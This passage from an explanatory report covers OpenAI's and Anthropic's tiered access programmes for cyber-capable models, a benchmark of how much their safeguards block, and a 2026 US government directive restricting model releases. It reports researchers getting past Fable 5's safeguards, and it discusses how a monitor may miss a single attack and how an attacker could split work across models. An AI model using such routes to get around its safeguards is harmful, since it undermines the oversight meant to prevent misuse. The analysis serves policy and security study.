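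*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) shows what the tiers change in practice. OpenAI asked two versions of GPT-5.5 for a proof-of-concept exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The public version refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable software instead. The version for approved defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on.

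OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live website. The version for approved defenders declined and suggested ways to check for the flaw without exploiting it. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built a tool for the attack and tested it on the practice server. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

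The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers above ordinary access. The table is based on OpenAI's guide as it stood on 30 November.

| Level | Who qualifies | Models that refuse less | What needs further approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | None | Any reduction in refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, organisations and governments | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Newer general models and all specialised cyber models |
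| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | All of the above, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |

Someone with only Blue approval can use the newest general models, but these refuse as often as they do for the public. However, Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models. Independent researchers have no such organisation and can't normally apply for Red, so they have to choose between OpenAI's best model and a more permissive one. In November OpenAI said it was working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users generally.

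OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use at least one physical security key, a small device that confirms who is signing in. A thief who stole an approved user's password could not sign in without the key.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic was more restrictive at first. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. The participants included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In June Anthropic added 150 organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It said that a wider release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, and that, as far as it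 knew, no developer had built them.

Anthropic ran a separate Cyber Verification Program for security professionals who used its less restricted models, Opus and Sonnet. The program was free and had a single level of access. Approved users faced fewer blocks on dual-use work but did not get access to Mythos.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class models. Fable 5 passed high-risk cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager said the company was being deliberately conservative and that this would affect some legitimate security work. Federal restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon followed, and nearly 150 security leaders asked the Trump administration to reverse them, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

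On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the older verification scheme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers. The table uses details from the company's guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, as of 2 December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software |
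| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier includes Anthropic's newest models, so the tiers differ in how much the safeguards block. This is better for a hospital's security team than OpenAI's arrangement, because the team can use the strongest model for defensive work without qualifying for offensive work. But it makes Anthropic more dependent on its blocking classifiers. Under Defense Access, the classifiers have to allow malware analysis while stopping the same model from carrying out an attack.

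### One firm's application

Suppose a penetration-testing firm, which clients hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, wants Red Team Access. It has 12 testers and three years in business but no formal accreditation. Anthropic's guide sets out the following process.

1. An administrator applies through an online portal, using the firm's own email domain. Anthropic verifies the administrator, who should have government photo identification and a phone ready for a live selfie. The firm supplies its legal name, address and business registration number.
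2. The firm describes its security work and how it will use Claude.
3. It provides evidence of that work. An accredited firm could submit its accreditation alone. This firm has to show that it registered at least a year ago, that it publicly offers testing services, and that at least two of its testers hold qualifications in offensive security. It also needs a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past year, with confidential details removed.
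4. It attests that it runs background checks, controls its testers' devices and restricts their outbound network connections, among other precautions.
5. Anthropic reviews the application. The target is two weeks, but in early December the company said that reviews were taking longer because of high demand. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that tier while it waits.
6. After approval, the administrator gives access to the testers on the team named in the application.
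7. The firm applies again for permission to work for clients. By default, approval covers only security work on an organisation's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. This second decision takes about a week.

The last step matters a great deal to this firm because its whole business is working on other people's systems. Anthropic would treat the firm's testing as a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and check the results before clients see them. Clients may not send requests to the model or see its raw answers. A company officer must sign off on the application, and the firm needs separate approval for any other service it wants to offer.

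Anthropic therefore approves the firm, its team and its type of service, but not each job. The firm may attack only systems it has permission to test, but the guide does not require it to send Anthropic each new client's permission. In-house and government red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic doesn't list that confirmation among the evidence it asks testing firms to provide, even though they usually attack someone else's systems.

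A firm that Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days. This helps an honest firm that sent the wrong document, but a dishonest applicant can use each refusal to improve the next attempt. The identity check should make it harder to reapply under another name. Unaccredited firms must also be at least a year old, which stops a refused applicant from reapplying a week later through a newly registered, unaccredited company.

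At OpenAI, the same firm would apply for Daybreak Red as an organisation. OpenAI may ask about the firm's security capabilities, its planned work and the workspace it will use. The guide gives no target time for a decision. An approved organisation may test systems it does not own if it has explicit permission, but it may not let outside customers use its access. OpenAI directs businesses that want to build customer-facing services to a separate partner programme.

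### What approved users still can't do

Approval under either programme is standing access, and neither guide sets a date on which it ends, although both companies can withdraw it.

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, even for approved users. An administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, and the user then has to switch it on for a request. This reduces accidental use, but it isn't per-use authorisation, because users switch it on for their own requests.

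An organisation with Red approval needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted cyber model, and can send it API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

Automated blocks are the closest either company comes to deciding on each use. In May, OpenAI's safeguards still stopped approved defenders from using GPT-5.5 to steal passwords, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. Anthropic's Red Team Access still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Anthropic also prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference in every tier, including Specialized Access.

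Neither guide describes a way to get a single blocked action approved. A firm whose test needs an action that Red Team Access forbids would have to apply for the higher tier, Specialized Access, and explain what it cannot do under Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government together vet every applicant for Specialized Access in depth. If the firm needs the action only once a year, a single-use approval would be a better fit, because the firm would not have broader access for the rest of the year.

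Both companies rely on monitoring to find misuse that the blocks miss. Anthropic normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data, and its staff review the conversations that automated checks flag. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models may use the programme internally without having their data retained. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the data on cloud systems they control.

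OpenAI treats data retention separately, so Daybreak approval doesn't entitle anyone to have their data deleted immediately. In April it warned that it might limit access to permissive models where it could not see how customers used them, particularly on other companies' platforms.

Retention creates a risk for the testing firm's clients. An AI company's servers may hold details of their unrepaired flaws, along with working exploits, which would be very useful to a thief. Some clients will probably refuse, and the work the firm then does without the model counts as deterred use.

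### Anthropic's CyScenarioBench test

Anthropic tested whether its tiers changed what a model would do. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each challenge under three safeguard settings. Help Net Security reported the results.

| Setting | Attempts | Attempts with a block | Successful attempts |
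|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the programme | 50 | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 50 | 0 | 34 |

Red Team Access removed practically all the protection against these tasks. The model succeeded in 68% of its attempts, compared with 67.6% when Anthropic switched off the safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The two figures are this close partly by luck, since with only 50 attempts, chance could easily move the result by 13 percentage points in either direction. Five attempts at the same challenge also provide less evidence than attempts at five different ones. But the safeguards blocked none of the 50 attempts, which is clearer evidence that little protection remained.

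According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could share advanced cyber skills safely with more defenders. The results support part of that claim, since the public version stopped every attempt and someone with only Defense Access could not get the model to complete most of these operations. If success on the benchmark were a fair measure of possible damage, mistakenly approving someone for Defense Access would cause about an eighth as much harm as mistakenly approving them for Red Team Access. That would justify deciding on Defense Access applications in two days and asking for much less evidence.

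However, the test measured the safeguards and not how often reviewers vet applicants correctly. For example, nobody in it applied for access with a forged certificate. The benchmark does show how much depends on the reviewers, because a criminal whom Anthropic approved for Red Team Access by mistake would get the same model that succeeded 34 times out of 50.

The test also doesn't show how often Defense Access interferes with legitimate work. Most of the 46 blocked attempts were probably blocked correctly, since the tier isn't meant for multistage attacks. To measure false refusals, Anthropic would have to run ordinary defensive tasks, such as examining malware or confirming a flaw, under the same settings. Anthropic warns approved users in its guide that they may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work.

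A determined attacker might also use Defense Access for only part of an operation. Confirming that a flaw is exploitable is permitted defensive work, and the attacker could do the remaining steps with an open-weight model. Four completed operations out of 50 may therefore understate how useful the tier would be to such an attacker.

### What Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic's other published figures concern the benefits of access. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. By 6 October, more than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, had been rated critical or high severity.

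The participants reported these numbers themselves. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic had only 33 reports, organisations classified their findings in different ways, and fewer than half said how many flaws they had repaired, often because repairs were still under way. The average would be about 3,900 vulnerabilities per report, so a few large software companies could account for most of the total.

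Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher than reported, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Glasswing had roughly 200 partners after June, so about one in six reported if each report came from a different partner. Multiplying by five would be reasonable if the other partners had found nearly as many flaws on average. But partners that found few flaws may have been less likely to report, and many of the 150 organisations that joined in June had less time to look for them.

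A vulnerability that has been found remains just as dangerous until somebody repairs it. Two days after publishing the count, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. OpenAI's figure for Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, is much smaller but more informative because it measures repairs. In April the company said the tool had contributed to repairing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities.

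The count of 129,000 vulnerabilities also isn't evidence that Anthropic was right to restrict the model. Some partners told Anthropic that Mythos had saved them months or years of work, which suggests that the model was very useful to them. Organisations that Anthropic had not admitted missed that benefit, so the count is as strong a reason to admit more defenders as it is evidence of what the first ones achieved.

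### Waiting times, refusals and misuse

Waiting times are the best documented part of the process, though most published figures are targets. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. By December the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, with a warning about delays. Anthropic doesn't say how long delays last. A wait of several weeks would use up part of the few months that defenders have before open-weight models catch up.

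Neither company's guide gives the number of applications, the share that reviewers refused, or the number of approved users who later misused a model. Even a published refusal rate would be ambiguous, like those of insurers and judges.

Vetting can fail for technical reasons. In November, OpenAI reported on its troubleshooting page that it had corrected a fault in its identity verification and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and told the users to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. The need for new checks suggests that some people may have received access without being properly verified. The notice doesn't explain the fault, give the number of affected accounts, or indicate whether their owners had misused the models.

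Applicants can find it difficult to challenge a decision. If an individual fails verification and remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. Withholding the explanation makes it harder for criminals to learn how to pass, but an honest researcher who failed because of a poor photograph may never find out why.

The companies could measure false approvals more directly by hiring people to apply under false pretences. Some might submit a forged certificate, and others might apply through a real company with no genuine testing business. The share who were approved would be much better evidence about the vetting than any benchmark score.

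### Control after approval

Even perfect vetting of applicants can't guarantee how they will behave once approved. A tester might attack a former employer, or a firm might pass an exploit to someone else. Withdrawing the firm's access doesn't delete copies of the exploit that have already left the provider's servers.

OpenAI and Anthropic continue to supervise users after approving them. They monitor requests, block the most dangerous actions and require customers to protect their accounts. Anthropic limits how many people in a firm can use the higher tiers, and both companies restrict access for an approved firm's own customers. These measures should make prolonged misuse riskier, because someone who carries out repeated attacks has to hide each one from the monitoring.

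They are less convincing for a single serious attack, because a monitor with access only to the conversation may be unable to distinguish the attack from an authorised test. Requiring proof of permission for each target would help more, but it would slow down every test and could expose clients' names and security problems to the AI company.

Anthropic's October guide said that, before admitting an organisation, the company also considers whether someone could later divert the capabilities or legally compel the organisation to share them. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A firm with an excellent record could therefore be at a disadvantage because of its clients.

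### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how access to the best models has become a competitive advantage for security companies, with Anthropic and OpenAI deciding who gets it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also lets both developers earn money from their strongest models while they consider going public.

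OpenAI anticipated this criticism in April, when it said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed using clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automating more of the decisions over time. It also says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

This reply is only partly persuasive, because OpenAI still judges how well an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which an identity check can't settle. That judgement may favour a large security vendor over a competent but little-known one. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer security tools, so they may be deciding on applications from competitors.

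Anthropic has gone further in publishing its requirements. A testing firm can see which accreditations count and what to provide if it has none, so a refusal should be less surprising. But Anthropic says that meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Refused applicants can apply again, but Anthropic doesn't offer them a review by anyone outside the company.

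### Small defenders

Glasswing began with some of the world's richest technology companies, which already had large security teams. Anthropic started with them because a flaw in widely used software can endanger millions of people, and the company that makes the software is usually best placed to repair it. But for the first two months, most hospitals and water companies had to wait for those repairs and could not use the same model to examine their own systems.

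Both companies have since made entry easier. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are open to individuals, and Anthropic expects many organisations that do defensive work to qualify for Defense Access. Its criteria also cover small security firms and volunteers who maintain open-source software. But the higher tiers are still closed to people working alone, so an independent penetration tester can't get the access that a firm with two qualified testers might.

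Security requirements are another obstacle. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer let Defense Access customers connect their software with long-lived passwords called API keys, and will require sign-in methods that resist phishing. These precautions are sensible for a dangerous tool, but a small utility that doesn't yet meet them may be among the organisations that most need help, and may have nobody with the time to make the changes. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, which excludes some defenders no matter how well they protect their accounts.

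The companies also help defenders without vetting every one. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits for security teams in February, and said in April that free scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. On 8 October it added free, regular scans of open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

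With a scan, the maintainer receives a list of flaws, and perhaps some proposed repairs, without needing direct access to the restricted model. This avoids much of the risk of approving the wrong person, although Anthropic still has to verify that the list goes to the project's real maintainers. The maintainers also still have to make the repairs. A volunteer who works on a project in the evenings could receive more reports in a week than they can check in a month, so their main constraint would be time rather than access to a model.

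## US government approval of individual AI customers in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic normally decide who may use their most capable models. For four weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government took part in those decisions. It had no law written for the purpose and had not finished designing its testing scheme, so officials improvised, first issuing an export order against Anthropic and then making a request to OpenAI.

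| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on early government access to new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
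| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |

### The June executive order

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

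The order also lets the developer and the government choose those partners together. Its stated aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so early access is meant to give defenders a head start. Later that month, the government used customer selection more as a way to exclude dangerous customers.

According to Just Security, Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft hours before its signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. Under the final version, the scheme cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence to release a model, and companies gain no rights they could enforce in court. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme, and the government intervened against both companies before then.

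### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it also covered citizens of allied countries.

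Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The directive itself did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify some software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

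If Anthropic's tests were fair, leakage for this capability was close to 100%, and withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm the report described. But Anthropic chose the tests, and it had a strong commercial reason to want the model back. Officials also had to consider whether a small hole in the safeguards meant someone would soon find a larger one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a method that defeats its safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

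On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The approval gave the named organisations standing access. Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing still had to wait.

The government lifted the remaining controls four days later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

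Anthropic also retrained its blocking classifier, which now stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones too, it is hard to see why the Commerce Department needed to act within hours.

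### GPT-5.6 and the 20 partners

By the time Anthropic got Mythos 5 back, the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

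Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company began, at the government's request, with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Read literally, this means only that OpenAI sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the government had approved the participation of about 20 companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, quotes a memo from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

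Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback, an account that makes these versions compatible. Altman's comments also suggest that the feedback mattered. According to TechCentral, he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

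Officials could therefore probably keep a company off the list. It is unknown whether they ever did, because neither side has published the names, the reasons or any refusals. The list had only about 20 companies, so officials could have investigated each one thoroughly or quickly approved them all.

OpenAI told Axios that the government supported a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns. The general release on 9 July came 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer.

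### How an export licence works

The directive against Anthropic drew on a much older system of case-by-case authorisation. American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send certain dual-use goods and technology abroad. Reviewers consider the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

1. The exporter applies, naming the item, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use.
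2. BIS reviews the application and consults other departments, such as Defense, State and Energy.
3. If they disagree, the case goes to an interdepartmental committee, and then to a more senior one if necessary.
4. BIS approves the application, often with conditions, refuses it, or returns it without a decision, for example because information is missing.

The rules give the departments 90 days to decide or to send the case to the President. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that this period is paused only in a few situations, such as while the applicant answers a question.

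The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025. Processing took an average of 62 days, up from 38 in 2023, according to figures from BIS reports cited by the US-China Business Council (2026). Applications fell by almost 20% over the same period, so a larger workload doesn't explain the delay. In the CSIS survey of technology exporters, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, though the respondents were mostly seeking licences related to semiconductors.

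Figures for refusals are older. BIS approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, but not all the rest were refused. In an earlier year, BIS approved 86.0% of applications, returned 12.3% without action and refused 1.7%, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. Shepardson reported for Reuters that, under the Biden administration, BIS refused or returned about 30% of applications involving China and took an average of 77 days to process them, compared with about 40 for all countries.

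These rates, like those for wiretaps and insurance claims, leave out requests that were never made. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the missing requests partly to the expense of applying.

This system was built for physical goods such as the H200, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. A licence can specify the buyer and the number of chips, and customs officers can stop a shipment that doesn't match. After delivery, though, Nvidia has little control over who uses the chips. By contrast, OpenAI can cut off a customer's access to a model on its servers at any time, but nothing passes through customs and the number of uses has no natural limit.

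Ordinary export licensing would also have been too slow for GPT-5.6. If the 20 partners had applied on 26 June and waited the average 62 days, their approvals would have arrived on 27 August, seven weeks after the public got the model. Some estimates put open-weight models four months behind closed ones, and a 62-day wait uses up about half of that lead. Licensing also needs a lot of staff. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024, or roughly one for every 52 applications processed the following year. Many of those employees work on enforcement, but the ratio is still far below the 6,800 decisions a year that each reviewer makes in the earlier worked example.

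### No criteria, deadline or appeal

The improvised process was faster than export licensing but much less predictable for companies. According to the Cato Institute, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic said that the 12 June letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards, and The Decoder reports that officials raised no objection when the company announced its release plans.

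Some criteria may need to stay secret, because if the government published the exact test for a dangerous model, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, since a company could know who decides, how long the decision takes and how to challenge it without learning anything about the test.

It was not even clear which agencies had to approve a release. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already shared its plans for a limited release with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. A large company can resolve this kind of confusion by having its chief executive talk to cabinet members, which a start-up probably couldn't do.

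Neither company had a deadline to rely on. Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations, which took 18 days but could have taken months. An exporter whom BIS refuses can appeal to a senior Commerce official, although Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. A company that the government kept off OpenAI's list had no decision to appeal and might not have known that anyone had considered it.

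Anthropic could not have verified its users' nationalities overnight, however willing it was. People can open an account without showing a passport, and many forms of identification, such as an American driving licence, don't establish citizenship. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". At Wybitul's upper limit of two dollars per identity check, checking 200 million of them would cost up to $400 million.

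Nationality is even harder to check when the customer is a business. If a bank connects Fable 5 to a program that its staff in six countries use, Anthropic sees requests from the bank but not from the individuals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that might send a request to either model and to work out which foreign employees could use it. Restricting access by nationality therefore leaves much of the checking to customers, who had no warning. Nationality is also a crude measure of danger, since the restriction blocks a British hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

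Anthropic has proposed a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, as a partial remedy for the lack of criteria. The scale is based on four questions, and Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

- How much more can the user do than with tools that are already available?
- How many kinds of attack does the bypass help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn the bypass into a real attack?
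- How easily can someone else find or learn the method?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the method that led to the directive would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would have given officials and the company something specific to argue about. However, AI developers would be writing the standard the government uses to judge them, so independent testers would need to apply it.

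### The security case and its critics

The government's case is based on a danger that the companies themselves describe. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Bove, officials feared that hostile users would get past the safeguards and use those abilities. A person familiar with the GPT-5.6 request told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the government wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

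Officials may also know things about customers that a company can't. An intelligence agency might recognise a respectable-looking business as a front for foreign spies, which an identity check would miss. This is probably the best argument for involving the government in choosing customers, as opposed to testing models. But no official has publicly shown that the government used such knowledge in June, and the 20 companies on the list were unlikely to include a front because OpenAI already trusted them.

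OpenAI objected that the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default. It accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release. Anthropic, by contrast, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Both companies stood to lose money from delay, though critics who don't sell models made the same complaints about procedure.

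Cato, which opposes licensing in general, argues that the informal system was in some ways worse than the FDA's. The FDA must follow an established process and decide on technical grounds, while the White House could restrict a company without publishing reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the government's poor relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

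OpenAI's treatment is some evidence against the theory that the government was only punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI had no similar dispute and still had to limit its launch. But OpenAI received a request before its launch and delayed general access by 13 days, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the models or politics explain the difference in treatment.

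In May, before the directive, Castro made a broader case against pre-approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. He predicted that technical decisions would become political once companies needed permission to release a model. He also argued that foreign developers would keep releasing open-weight models, so restrictions would burden American companies without stopping determined attackers. He recommended instead giving CAISI more money to evaluate models and putting more effort into repairing insecure systems.

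Castro's prediction about politics seems more plausible after June than it did in May. His argument about foreign models applies better to the flaws in the Amazon report, which an open-weight model could also find, than to finished browser exploits, which Kimi K3 could not produce. His warning about delay is also hard to apply to GPT-5.6. He compares model reviews with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years, but a 13-day preview is a minor drawback if it gives defenders time to repair serious flaws. The drawback is greater if the 20 partners are companies that already have excellent security teams.

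Some supporters of government review think the June order was too weak. The Just Security article on the May draft welcomes the classified test because it could show when a model has become dangerous, but criticises the administration for leaving participation voluntary. A binding rule would have one advantage for developers too, because Congress would have to specify what the government may and may not demand.

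### Legal authority

The President can't create a licensing system for AI models without a statute that gives him the power. A separate Just Security article argues that if he imposed a mandatory scheme without one, courts would immediately block it. Recent Supreme Court decisions make them more likely to block it, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance.

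The US government used export law for its directive against Anthropic. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so an export order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls these regulations a strained fit for access to a model. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not the model itself. The answers don't exist until the user asks a question, so before then the user has at most potential access to any controlled technology in them, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The government could in principle have put the model itself on the list of controlled items, but the category for model parameters was part of a Biden-era rule that Trump officials cancelled in May 2025.

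Nobody has tested these arguments fully, and the government ended the controls after 18 days. The request to OpenAI is even harder to challenge, because the company agreed to it and there was no order to strike down.

### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

Congress could pass the missing statute, but requiring a licence for AI models might still conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed publication would damage national security.

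It is uncertain whether access to a model counts as speech. Castro thinks models are more like software or publishing than like drugs, and that the law should deal with misuse when it happens. An encryption case gives this view some support. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring an export licence to publish encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint. However, the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide again.

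The government could reply that a model takes actions as well as producing text, and that the law can forbid an AI agent from breaking into a server without restricting anybody's opinions. That reply would justify a restriction on exploits much better than the June directive, which also stopped a French student in Boston from using Fable 5 to discuss politics or edit an essay. A restriction should be easier to defend in court the more closely it is limited to the dangerous capability.

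Officials who can legally approve speech in advance must still follow strict procedures. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, a prompt hearing before a judge, and proof from the censor that the law didn't protect the film. If courts treated models the same way, the government would need clear standards and a short deadline, and it would have to prove that a model was dangerous. Neither the directive nor the GPT-5.6 preview came close to meeting these conditions.

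An informal request can also violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not pressure private companies into suppressing speech they dislike. OpenAI received its request shortly after Anthropic lost two models, so it had good reason to worry about refusing. But a court would want evidence of an actual threat, and the government would answer that it was worried about hacking, not anything the model might express.

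### The framework by December 2026

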